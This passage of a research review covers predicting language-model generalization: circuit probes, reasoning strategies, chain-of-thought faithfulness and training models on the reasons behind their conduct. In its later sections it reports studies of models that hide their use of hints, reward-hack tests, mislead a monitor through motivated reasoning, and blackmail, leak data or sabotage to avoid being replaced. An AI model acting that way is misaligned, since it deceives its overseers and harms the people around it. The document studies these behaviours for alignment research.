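| Multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the answer | Options labeled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a distracting extra option |
| Pretend not to know about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; new wording |

They scored each method by AUC-ROC, which Li and colleagues also used for the parenthesis models. Here it measures how often a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

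Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 tests with changed prompts, and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the price task, an ordinary probe on the last word of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar prompts but only 0.627 when the currency changed, while counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. The probe apparently relied on a feature that correlated with correct answers in dollars but had little to do with how the model reached them.

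The advantage was largest where the change did the most harm. In the city task, the researchers put two examples from a single country in the prompt and then asked about a city in another country. Accuracy depended on which country the examples came from.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score (AUC-ROC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUC-ROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
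| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The model's confidence was a good enough guide with examples from Vietnam that there was no reason to look inside the model. It was a much poorer guide with examples from Suriname, where counterfactual simulation was still almost as good as it had been with the Vietnam examples.

Forecasts also depend on a good account of how the model does the task. For the exam questions, the account covers how a model picks one of several options, but not how it solves problems in algebra or law. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Most tasks people give language models are more like the exam than the price check. But Huang and colleagues argue that even a partial account can help, as it did when they added a distracting option.

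They did little testing on larger models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, counterfactual simulation outperformed confidence on familiar questions about cities, scoring 0.877 to 0.649. They considered that it would take too much computation to run on a model with 70 billion.

### Two larger models judging code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both methods on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged in one word whether each program was correct. The models judged poorly, with accuracies between 57% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used the methods to predict which verdicts were right, including in a programming language they had not used to fit the methods.

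| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the result resembles that of Huang and colleagues. All three methods that read activations did equally well in a familiar language, but the two that used a located variable did better in a new one. For gpt-oss, neither of those two was significantly better than the best other method.

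The methods did even worse when the kind of programming problem changed. Campos and colleagues fitted them on contest puzzles and tested them on practical tasks. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 for Qwen and value probing 0.485, both slightly worse than guessing.

They also found that directions that control a model's answer don't always predict whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues had found that variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, until that accuracy approached 100%. In some later layers of gpt-oss, over 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, but value probing in those layers predicted no better than it did with random directions. Value probing did better in earlier layers, where only 54% to 64% of swaps succeeded. The later directions may only encode the model's final "yes" or "no", which would be there whether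 or not the model had judged the program well.

To a large extent, the methods detected how hard a problem was. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, value probing scored about 0.62 for Qwen in a new language, no better than an ordinary probe.

In a related experiment, they tried to predict whether a program would pass its tests. In familiar languages, a probe that read Qwen's activations before Qwen wrote any code scored 0.891, and one that read them while Qwen judged the finished program scored 0.886. The early probe makes a real forecast, but it seems to rely on how hard the problem is for the model, and it doesn't identify the procedure the model will use.

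### Ranking models before the new data arrive

All these methods need the new input, and some also need the model's answer to it. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) instead forecasts which of 48 image classifiers will do best on an unseen style of picture. The classifiers learned to recognize seven kinds of object in three styles, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the researchers then tested them on a fourth, such as sketches.

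For each classifier, they found the circuit for each kind of object in each training style, and calculated

score = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects

with both averages taken across styles. A classifier scores well if it recognizes painted and photographed dogs in much the same way, and uses a different circuit for horses. The idea resembles Sun's, but Banerjee and colleagues calculate the score without any pictures in the new style.

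The ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the new style. Accuracy on held-out pictures in the familiar styles, a natural baseline, correlated at 0.73. On two larger image collections, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for the baseline.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to using a circuit to forecast behavior on unseen data. But the classifiers differed in architecture and training method, and no baseline used those settings directly as predictors, although in Li and colleagues' parenthesis models the settings alone were hard to beat. The score still ranked classifiers well within a single architecture, so architecture can't fully explain its success, but the training method might account for much of the rest.

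The score also needs several training styles to compare. With only one, its correlation with accuracy was between about 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes reliable as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes that classifiers with better OOD accuracy have higher scores, an assumption they support only with experiments.

### Carrying a finding to other data and other models

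A circuit found on one set of inputs often works less well on another, even in the same model. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found that circuits for one type of relation between words transferred better to closely related types, and that much of what transferred was a core shared by all the types. In the study of task variants described in the previous section, Rai and colleagues found that overlap between circuits only roughly predicted transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.54 for pairs in which both did, so overlap couldn't distinguish partial transfer from full transfer.

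It isn't obvious what counts as the same circuit in two different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in one model to do the same job as the first head in another. Trott suggests comparing circuits by what they do, when they develop in training, how deep in the network they are, how they connect to other components, and what patterns they form in the weights.

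Trott tried this out on attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding word or word fragment. The study covered nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every model, slightly earlier in larger ones. Their location varied much more. In the smallest models, they tended to be in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the models' predictions.

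A forecast can carry over to a new model even if the relevant variable is in a different location, because Distributed Alignment Search can look for that variable again in each model. However, the new model must solve the task by similar steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews encouraging evidence from Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components changed during training, but the overall algorithm remained stable and tended to recur at different model sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses the circuits of one language model to predict those of another.

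Models from different families may have less in common. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differed between architectures in models with about a billion parameters. If this is also true of the largest models, a circuit found in Llama 3 would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyze each model separately.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools could soon do that, so findings wouldn't need to transfer. Automation would help find circuits, but a forecast also depends on how a circuit relates to success. Campos and colleagues ran the same search in both of their models and found variables that controlled the verdict in each. They had to check the predictions against programs with known results to learn that the variable was useful in Qwen and, in the layers where the search had worked best, useless in gpt-oss.

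## Strategies visible in written reasoning

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought without analyzing its circuits. If a model solves easy problems by a method that also works on harder ones, it seems reasonable to predict that it will solve the harder ones too. The prediction fails if the model changes its method when the problems change, and it may fail if the written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

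### Working backward from an output

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used puzzles about strings of digits to study changes of method. The model sees an output and the Python code for a function that turns one string into another, and has to find several inputs that give that output.

One of the functions replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, and the last digit with its distance from the first. Suppose the output is 231. If the input digits are a, b and c, then

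|a − b| = 2, |b − c| = 3, |c − a| = 1

Derivation uses these equations to work out the digits. Since b is 2 away from a and 3 away from c, while a and c are 1 apart, a must lie between b and c. One possibility is that b = a − 2 and c = a + 1. Then a = 2 gives 203, and a = 3 gives 314.

In enumeration, the model guesses whole strings and checks each one. Counting up from 000, it would find 130 on the 131st try and 203 on the 204th. This is slow but feasible with three digits, because 14 of the 1,000 possible strings are right. With ten digits, there are 10 billion strings to try.

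Pang and Wang used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 18 such functions. They rewarded correct answers in the right format, whatever method the model used. The ID test used six new functions, with outputs of four to six digits, and asked for two inputs. Four OOD tests were harder:

- **More answers:** the model had to find three to six inputs.
- **Longer outputs:** the outputs had six to ten digits.
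- **Both:** the outputs were longer and the model had to find more inputs.
- **Length change:** the functions had inputs and outputs of different lengths.

Another AI model labeled each reasoning trace (the text of one chain of thought) as enumeration if it consisted mostly of guesses at whole strings, and as derivation otherwise. Its labels matched the researchers' on 96 of 100 traces.

On the ID test, the model used derivation in 85% of its traces and was about 90% accurate. It used derivation in less than half of its traces on every OOD test except the one that only required more answers. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on that test but fell to 6% on the length-change test. In most of its failures, it kept trying digits until it reached its length limit.

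A reader of the ID traces would have described the model's usual method correctly and still made a bad forecast. The same thing happened with the parenthesis models that followed the first-symbol rule on unfamiliar strings. Here the model wrote its strategy in plain English, but a strategy isn't more likely to persist because people can read it.

### Training on problems with one answer

Pang and Wang restored derivation indirectly, by training a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one right answer. In one of the single-answer problems, the function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, so 472 becomes 385. To recover the input, the model subtracts 1 from each digit of 385 and reverses the result.

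These problems resemble the OOD tests less than the original ones do, because none of them requires several answers. The two models were about equally accurate on the ID test, so that score could not be used to distinguish them. On the length-change test, however, the second model used derivation in about 92% of its traces and reached 25% accuracy. Repeating the training with different seeds and data gave similar results. The table shows averages over three runs on the length-change test.

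| Training problems | Traces using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers only | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Equal mix of one answer and several | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The larger number of functions in the mixed training does not seem to explain the improvement by itself, because adding the same number of functions with several answers did not improve the original model. The problems with one answer were not consistently harder either, since the second model ended training with a slightly higher reward than the first.

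This is good evidence that training can change which strategy a model uses on unfamiliar problems. However, the second model's accuracy was still low. Like the models that added by following a written program, it often chose a suitable method but made mistakes carrying it out.

The model trained on a 3:1 mix of problems with one answer and problems with several used derivation most often, but the model trained on an equal mix was the most accurate. Pang and Wang examined 128 out-of-distribution problems on which models trained on different mixtures disagreed. The model trained on the largest share of one-answer problems made execution errors on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mix model. In one case, the former set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and gave two wrong answers.

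The models also differed a little on ordinary mathematics. Across six benchmarks, the original model averaged 35.9% accuracy and the model with mixed training averaged 39.8%, up from 35.1% before either kind of training. The gains were uneven, and on one contest the two models differed by only three problems out of 30. The original model did slightly better on a benchmark where long, careful calculation helps.

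### Information per step

Pang and Wang explain why training might favor derivation by measuring how much each step narrows the search. If Y is the set of possible answers and Y* the set of right ones, finding a right answer requires

D = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|)

bits of information. In the example with output 231, D = log₂(1,000/14), or about 6.2 bits. Rejecting one guess leaves 999 candidates out of 1,000, which is worth about 0.001 bits. Once a is 2, the equation |a − b| = 2 leaves only 0 and 4 for b. Going from ten possible digits to two is worth about 2.3 bits.

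If a model can take at most T steps and each step provides at most log₂ b bits, it can get the D bits it needs only if T log₂ b ≥ D. Longer strings increase D, so a method that gains very little per step soon needs more than T steps.

The reward depends on the answer, so it isn't obvious how training could favor a particular kind of step. Let p(s) be the probability that the model will eventually succeed after writing the text s. The progress made by the next token (a word or word fragment) is

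Δpₜ = p(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ)

The changes in the probability of success from each token, Δp, add up to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the probability of success at the start. Pang and Wang prove that rewarding only the final result credits each token, on average, according to its Δp. Steps that eliminate many candidates tend to raise the probability of success more, so RL can reinforce them even if nobody grades the reasoning.

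When a problem has only one answer, a random guess is less likely to succeed, so derivation has a greater advantage over guessing. By the same argument, derivation should also become more common if the model has less room to write or constraints rule out some answers. Pang and Wang found that both changes increased the use of derivation, but neither matched the overall accuracy of the mixed training.

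The argument explains well why RL might teach derivation, but it explains less well why the original model learned derivation and then stopped using it. Enumeration becomes even less effective as problems get harder, so a model that always chose the more informative step would have kept using derivation.

### Forecasting the strategy itself

The original model's activations gave some indication of its strategy before it had written any reasoning. Pang and Wang trained a probe on OOD traces to predict whether a trace would use derivation or enumeration. The probe did significantly better than a baseline at the start of the original model's traces, but for the model with mixed training it did so only after the model had begun to analyze the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the original model may commit to a strategy before considering what the problem requires.

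At the start of a trace, a baseline that used only how often each strategy occurred for a given function and test reached 76% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of what the probe could predict was therefore available without looking inside the model. The probe also had to be trained on out-of-distribution traces, so someone who had seen only in-distribution traces could not have used it as a warning.

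A forecast is easier if the model does keep using the same step. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyze models that solve long problems by repeating a step they learned on short ones. They prove that the error on the long problem is at most the sum of the errors on the individual steps, times a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. The sum can still grow as the problem gets longer. In their experiments, they also found that the model's writing down the current state as it went along was crucial.

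### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Most reasoning traces don't divide neatly into two strategies. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) draws on cognitive science to define 28 elements that a trace might contain, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Staying consistent; building complex ideas from simple ones |
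| Control of one's own reasoning | 5 | Managing goals; judging what one knows |
| Ways of organizing information | 7 | By sequence, hierarchy or cause |
| Operations | 12 | Checking a step; working backward from a goal |

The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for these elements in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They also recorded people thinking aloud while solving 30 problems, which gave them 1,346 human traces to compare with traces from 15 models on the same problems.

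Much the same elements accompanied success in people and models. They included reasoning forward from known facts, picking out the relevant details, and dividing a problem into parts. On algorithmic and diagnostic problems, the sequence most strongly associated with success began with picking out the relevant details. Models more often began by reasoning forward, doing so in 36% of algorithmic traces and 45% of diagnostic ones.

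People and models differed more in how they monitored their own reasoning. On problems with no clear procedure or checkable answer, people paid more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models paid less. Models also checked their work much less on these problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work during training on problems with verifiable answers.

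An earlier version of the study, which had only 54 human traces, concluded that people use more abstraction than models, as The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported. One person, for example, solved a checkerboard puzzle with a short argument about the colors of the squares, while a model listed coordinates for thousands of tokens before finding a similar abstraction. With many more human traces, abstraction was instead more common in the models' traces. People may leave familiar steps unsaid when they think aloud, so even the larger comparison may miss some of their reasoning.

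Whether a model checked its steps was a much better sign of a correct answer than how logically coherent its reasoning was. On a scale from 0 to 2, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in correct human traces and 1.02 in incorrect ones, but for models the difference was only 0.18. Checking averaged 0.79 in correct model traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

A strategy that predicts failure on one set of problems may not predict it on another. Backtracking, or returning to correct an earlier step, was associated with failure on algorithmic problems. But on the 30 problems that people also solved, it was more common in the models' correct traces than in their incorrect ones.

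Li, Kargupta and colleagues also turned successful patterns into instructions and added them to the prompts of 15 models to test whether performance would improve. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points in the strongest five models, barely changed in the middle five, and fell by 3.6 points in the weakest five. The strongest five gained 18.8 points on dilemmas, where no option is clearly satisfactory.

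The gain on dilemmas may partly be due to how responses were graded. For problems without a verifiable answer, the grader compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The instructions might therefore have made responses more like Claude's without improving the reasoning. This wouldn't explain the smaller gains on problems with verifiable answers.

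### Giving one model's reasoning to another

If written reasoning contains a usable method, another model should be able to follow it to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, using five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took one model's chain of thought, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave it to the other models in place of their own reasoning.

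On a set of medical calculations, sharing reasoning between models raised their agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so the shared reasoning influenced their conclusions whether or not it was correct. OpenThinker-7B got 24% of the calculations right with its own reasoning and 44% with reasoning from the larger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning and 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

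RL could make a model's reasoning more persuasive to other models without making it more accurate. After RL on the medical calculations, when the other models used reasoning from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, they agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With another model's reasoning, both agreement and accuracy rose considerably.

These results show that other models can use information in the text, but not that the original model used it in the same way. Removing the stated answer may also leave nearly all the calculation in place. If a trace already gives the two numbers to add, a second model can finish the sum without understanding the method in general. Predicting the first model's answer this way also requires its reasoning about that problem, so this approach can't predict what the model will do with a problem it hasn't yet seen.

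### Whether the text reflects what produced the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers sometimes assume that chains of thought are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the technique as a way to make models interpretable.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) used such tests and found that models often revealed their use of hints less than 20% of the time. Training models to use their reasoning more effectively made it somewhat more faithful, but the improvement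 soon leveled off. Models trained in settings where cheating could earn a high score learned to cheat, and in most cases they almost never mentioned it.

The rate depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate also depends on the grader, according to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may answer differently from one run to the next, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. A single "faithfulness score" for a model would therefore be of little use for predicting whether its next explanation is reliable.

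METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that these tests set too high a standard for written reasoning. A model can use a simple clue such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to mention the clue. But if a clue takes several steps to work out, the model may need to write those steps down. METR therefore gave models clues of varying difficulty for mathematics problems they could not otherwise solve.

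Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2". A model might write that it dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. It has lied about where the calculation came from, but METR counts its reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense because the important steps are visible. The reasoning is not faithful in the strict sense, which requires the model to admit that it used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 traces with clues that the models couldn't use without reasoning in writing, and found only three that plausibly failed even the relaxed standard. An AI detector that saw the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't.

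METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues consistently, which may also have made them mention the clues more. The detector also identified what a model had already done rather than predicting what it would do next. But the study is evidence against the claim that unfaithful reasoning is useless. Written reasoning can omit or misstate a cause and still contain enough evidence for a reader to identify the procedure the model used, particularly when the model had to write to solve the problem.

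### Reasoning toward a fixed conclusion

A faithful account of a model's reasoning can still mislead if that reasoning serves to justify a conclusion the model already favors. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology. They distinguish it from unfaithfulness because the text may accurately record biased reasoning.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded the model for recommending immediate benefits over larger delayed ones, and in another they rewarded the reverse. They then gave each trained model a list of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned.

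As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and produced more motivated reasoning, as judged by a larger model. For example, when the principles favored long-term benefit, a model chose an immediate reward and dismissed the delayed one on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

A reader who believed such an explanation would expect the model to choose the delayed reward if that reward would clearly be useful in a year. The training history would be a better basis for prediction, because it favored immediate rewards regardless of the reason given. Training history was also enough to predict the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents.

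The reasoning also misled a monitor, an AI model that checks another model's output for violations. Howe and Carroll used the untrained version of the same Llama model as the monitor. It sometimes correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning, and the number of such cases grew as training went on. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, so the reasoning usually contained enough clues for a more capable model to catch the violation.

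The experiments used only one small model and one run per setting. The main prompt also asked the model to say what it thought was right before considering the principles, which may have encouraged it to justify its first answer. When the researchers only told the models to follow the principles, compliance was higher, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. The researchers also chose tasks that a model could answer without writing out its reasoning, and they leave open whether motivated reasoning would be less common when written reasoning is necessary.

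*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) identifies motivated reasoning more directly, by comparing a model's answers with and without a hint. It counts the reasoning as motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer. Researchers can then try to predict these cases from the model's activations, even before the model writes anything. As with the probe for derivation, this would be useful only if the activations predicted more than the prompt alone did.

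### Testing explanations by what they predict

Most faithfulness tests check whether an explanation describes what produced an answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, a reader might expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

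They gave 18 models questions on subjects including health, income and moral dilemmas, each with two possible answers. Five other models then predicted how each would answer a related question. They made one prediction from its original answer alone and another after also reading its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

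If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain would be 0.1/0.3, or 33% of the possible improvement.

Explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself, not just good general reasons for its answer.

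This is a forecast in the first section's sense, with a baseline that used behavior alone. It also shows that a description can be useful without fully explaining the causes, just as some attention patterns were useful for the parenthesis models.

For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

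The related questions differed from the originals in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Mayne and colleagues kept the questions similar so that the predictors wouldn't have to guess what the model knew about unrelated facts. The gains therefore show that explanations help predict behavior in similar cases. A test on less familiar cases would also have to consider that the model might stop following its explanation, as the string-puzzle model did when it switched from deriving answers to guessing.

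## Training the same conduct with different reasons

A model may stop following its explanation in a new situation because its training never depended on that explanation. Training rewards what a model does, and several reasons can lead to the same action. Researchers have therefore trained models on roughly the same conduct while varying the reasons attached to it, then tested whether the models behave differently in situations the training did not cover. These results matter to developers because they can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation, and they hope a model that learns why an action is right will work out what to do in the others.

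### Many motives for the same reward

Suppose a developer uses RL to train a model to write code and rewards it for passing tests. Different motives could lead the model to pass them. "Motive" here means what a model's choices tend to bring about, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The table shows how a model with each of four motives might behave in two situations that ordinary training tasks don't include.

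| Motive | One of the tests is wrong | Developers openly offer a high reward for doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code the user asked for | Writes correct code and fails the test | Refuses |
| Pass the tests | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | Unclear |
| Earn reward | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | Accepts |
| Get released and gain influence | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | Refuses, to avoid exposure |

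The behavioral selection argument is that training strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded behavior, so training can't select between motives that produce the same behavior. If some tests are wrong, training favors the other three motives over the one the developer intended. A model could also have no overall motive, only a collection of habits that each work on one kind of task.

Which motive a model ends up with then depends partly on what made some motives more likely than others to begin with. A motive might be common in the text the model learned from, or easier for the network to represent. A loose comparison is with updating a belief on evidence:

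odds of motive A over B after training = odds before training × P(training behavior | A) / P(training behavior | B)

If both motives would produce the training behavior, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Teaching a model the reasons for its conduct is meant to change the odds before training.

Networks don't literally do this calculation, and it leaves out some effects of the order of events in training. A model that developers catch cheating early in training might never try a subtler form of cheating that would have earned more reward. The argument therefore helps researchers list the motives that fit a model's training, but they can't use it to identify which of those motives a particular model has.

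### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with preferences about cheese. A model spec is a document stating how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations. During midtraining, the researchers trained the model on varied AI-written documents that discuss the spec.

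Researchers wrote two specs for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed them to a general preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

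That leaves two possible explanations. The documents might have changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, or they might have taught it the value directly, making the conversations irrelevant. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that models trained on the documents alone generalized less well than models trained on both, which supports the first explanation.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. To separate the two explanations, they calculated

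T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. If the two kinds of training simply add up, the result is 0. A positive result means that the documents had a larger effect when the cheese conversations followed.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
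| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five were not statistically significant. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once per condition and lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Still, their results suggest that documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but that nobody can yet predict which value a given model will adopt.

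### An email agent facing replacement

The same method had a much larger effect on a test of agentic misalignment, which is when a model working as an agent takes harmful action to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

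Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a spec that explains why fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it. The baseline used only the conversations. In both cases in the table, the conversations included a chain of thought.

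| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The conversations contained no long email tasks, so the test's format was well outside the training data, but the spec dealt directly with the test's subject, self-preservation. The result is good evidence that a model can apply principles from documents in a new format, and weaker evidence that the principles would help with a danger the spec doesn't mention.

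How much the documents helped also depended on the model and the amount of fine-tuning. When Baines and colleagues retested the released versions of the models, the rates for Qwen2.5 were about the same as before. For Qwen3, the rate was 14% with conversations only and 10.7% with both conversations and documents, a much smaller gap than before.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. When the conversations had no chain of thought, the documents helped at every size, and on Qwen3 they let a model reach similar results with about 60 times fewer conversations. But ordinary fine-tuning with a chain of thought eventually caught up on Qwen3. Both methods brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test could no longer show which was better. Learning the reasons first may therefore mainly reduce the number of conversations needed, at least on this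 test.

### Rules, explanations and subrules

Developers disagree about whether to give a model firm rules or explain the values behind them. OpenAI's model spec leans toward rules, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leans toward judgment. Explaining a rule's purpose might help a model apply it sensibly to cases the rule doesn't mention. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules would cover more cases.

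Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced harmful actions on the email test, so the improvement over bare rules can't be credited to explanations alone.

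Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The difference between explanations and subrules was large on Qwen2.5 but only two percentage points on Qwen3. One plausible reason explanations and subrules had different effects is that someone who knows what a rule is for will find it harder to read the rule as permission to do the opposite. The experiment doesn't test that directly, because the explanations also added statements about why the model should follow the rules.

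### Explaining a refusal to blackmail

A developer can also put the reasons in the example responses. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional test scenarios. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios and kept only those in which the model did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%.

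The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed the instruction before training, and again kept only transcripts where the model behaved well. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones often just declined the unethical option. Training on transcripts from the best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers cut every data set to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

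"Reasoning" in this study means the explanation the model gives the user, and the researchers had turned off its separate chain of thought. The study therefore concerns the effect of training a model on these explanations, and doesn't establish that they faithfully describe the computation behind its choices.

Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient results from conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, asks the model what to do, and gets thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the improved transcripts, which had reduced misconduct to about 1%. The advice data also produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment. Advice data would have helped little if the model were only learning how to respond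 to blackmail scenarios.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because the better explanations were also better responses in other ways. To make the advice data, Claude wrote a response while instructed to follow the constitution, then reviewed it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The first drafts presumably contained some ethical reasoning too, so its presence alone was not enough to reduce misconduct much.

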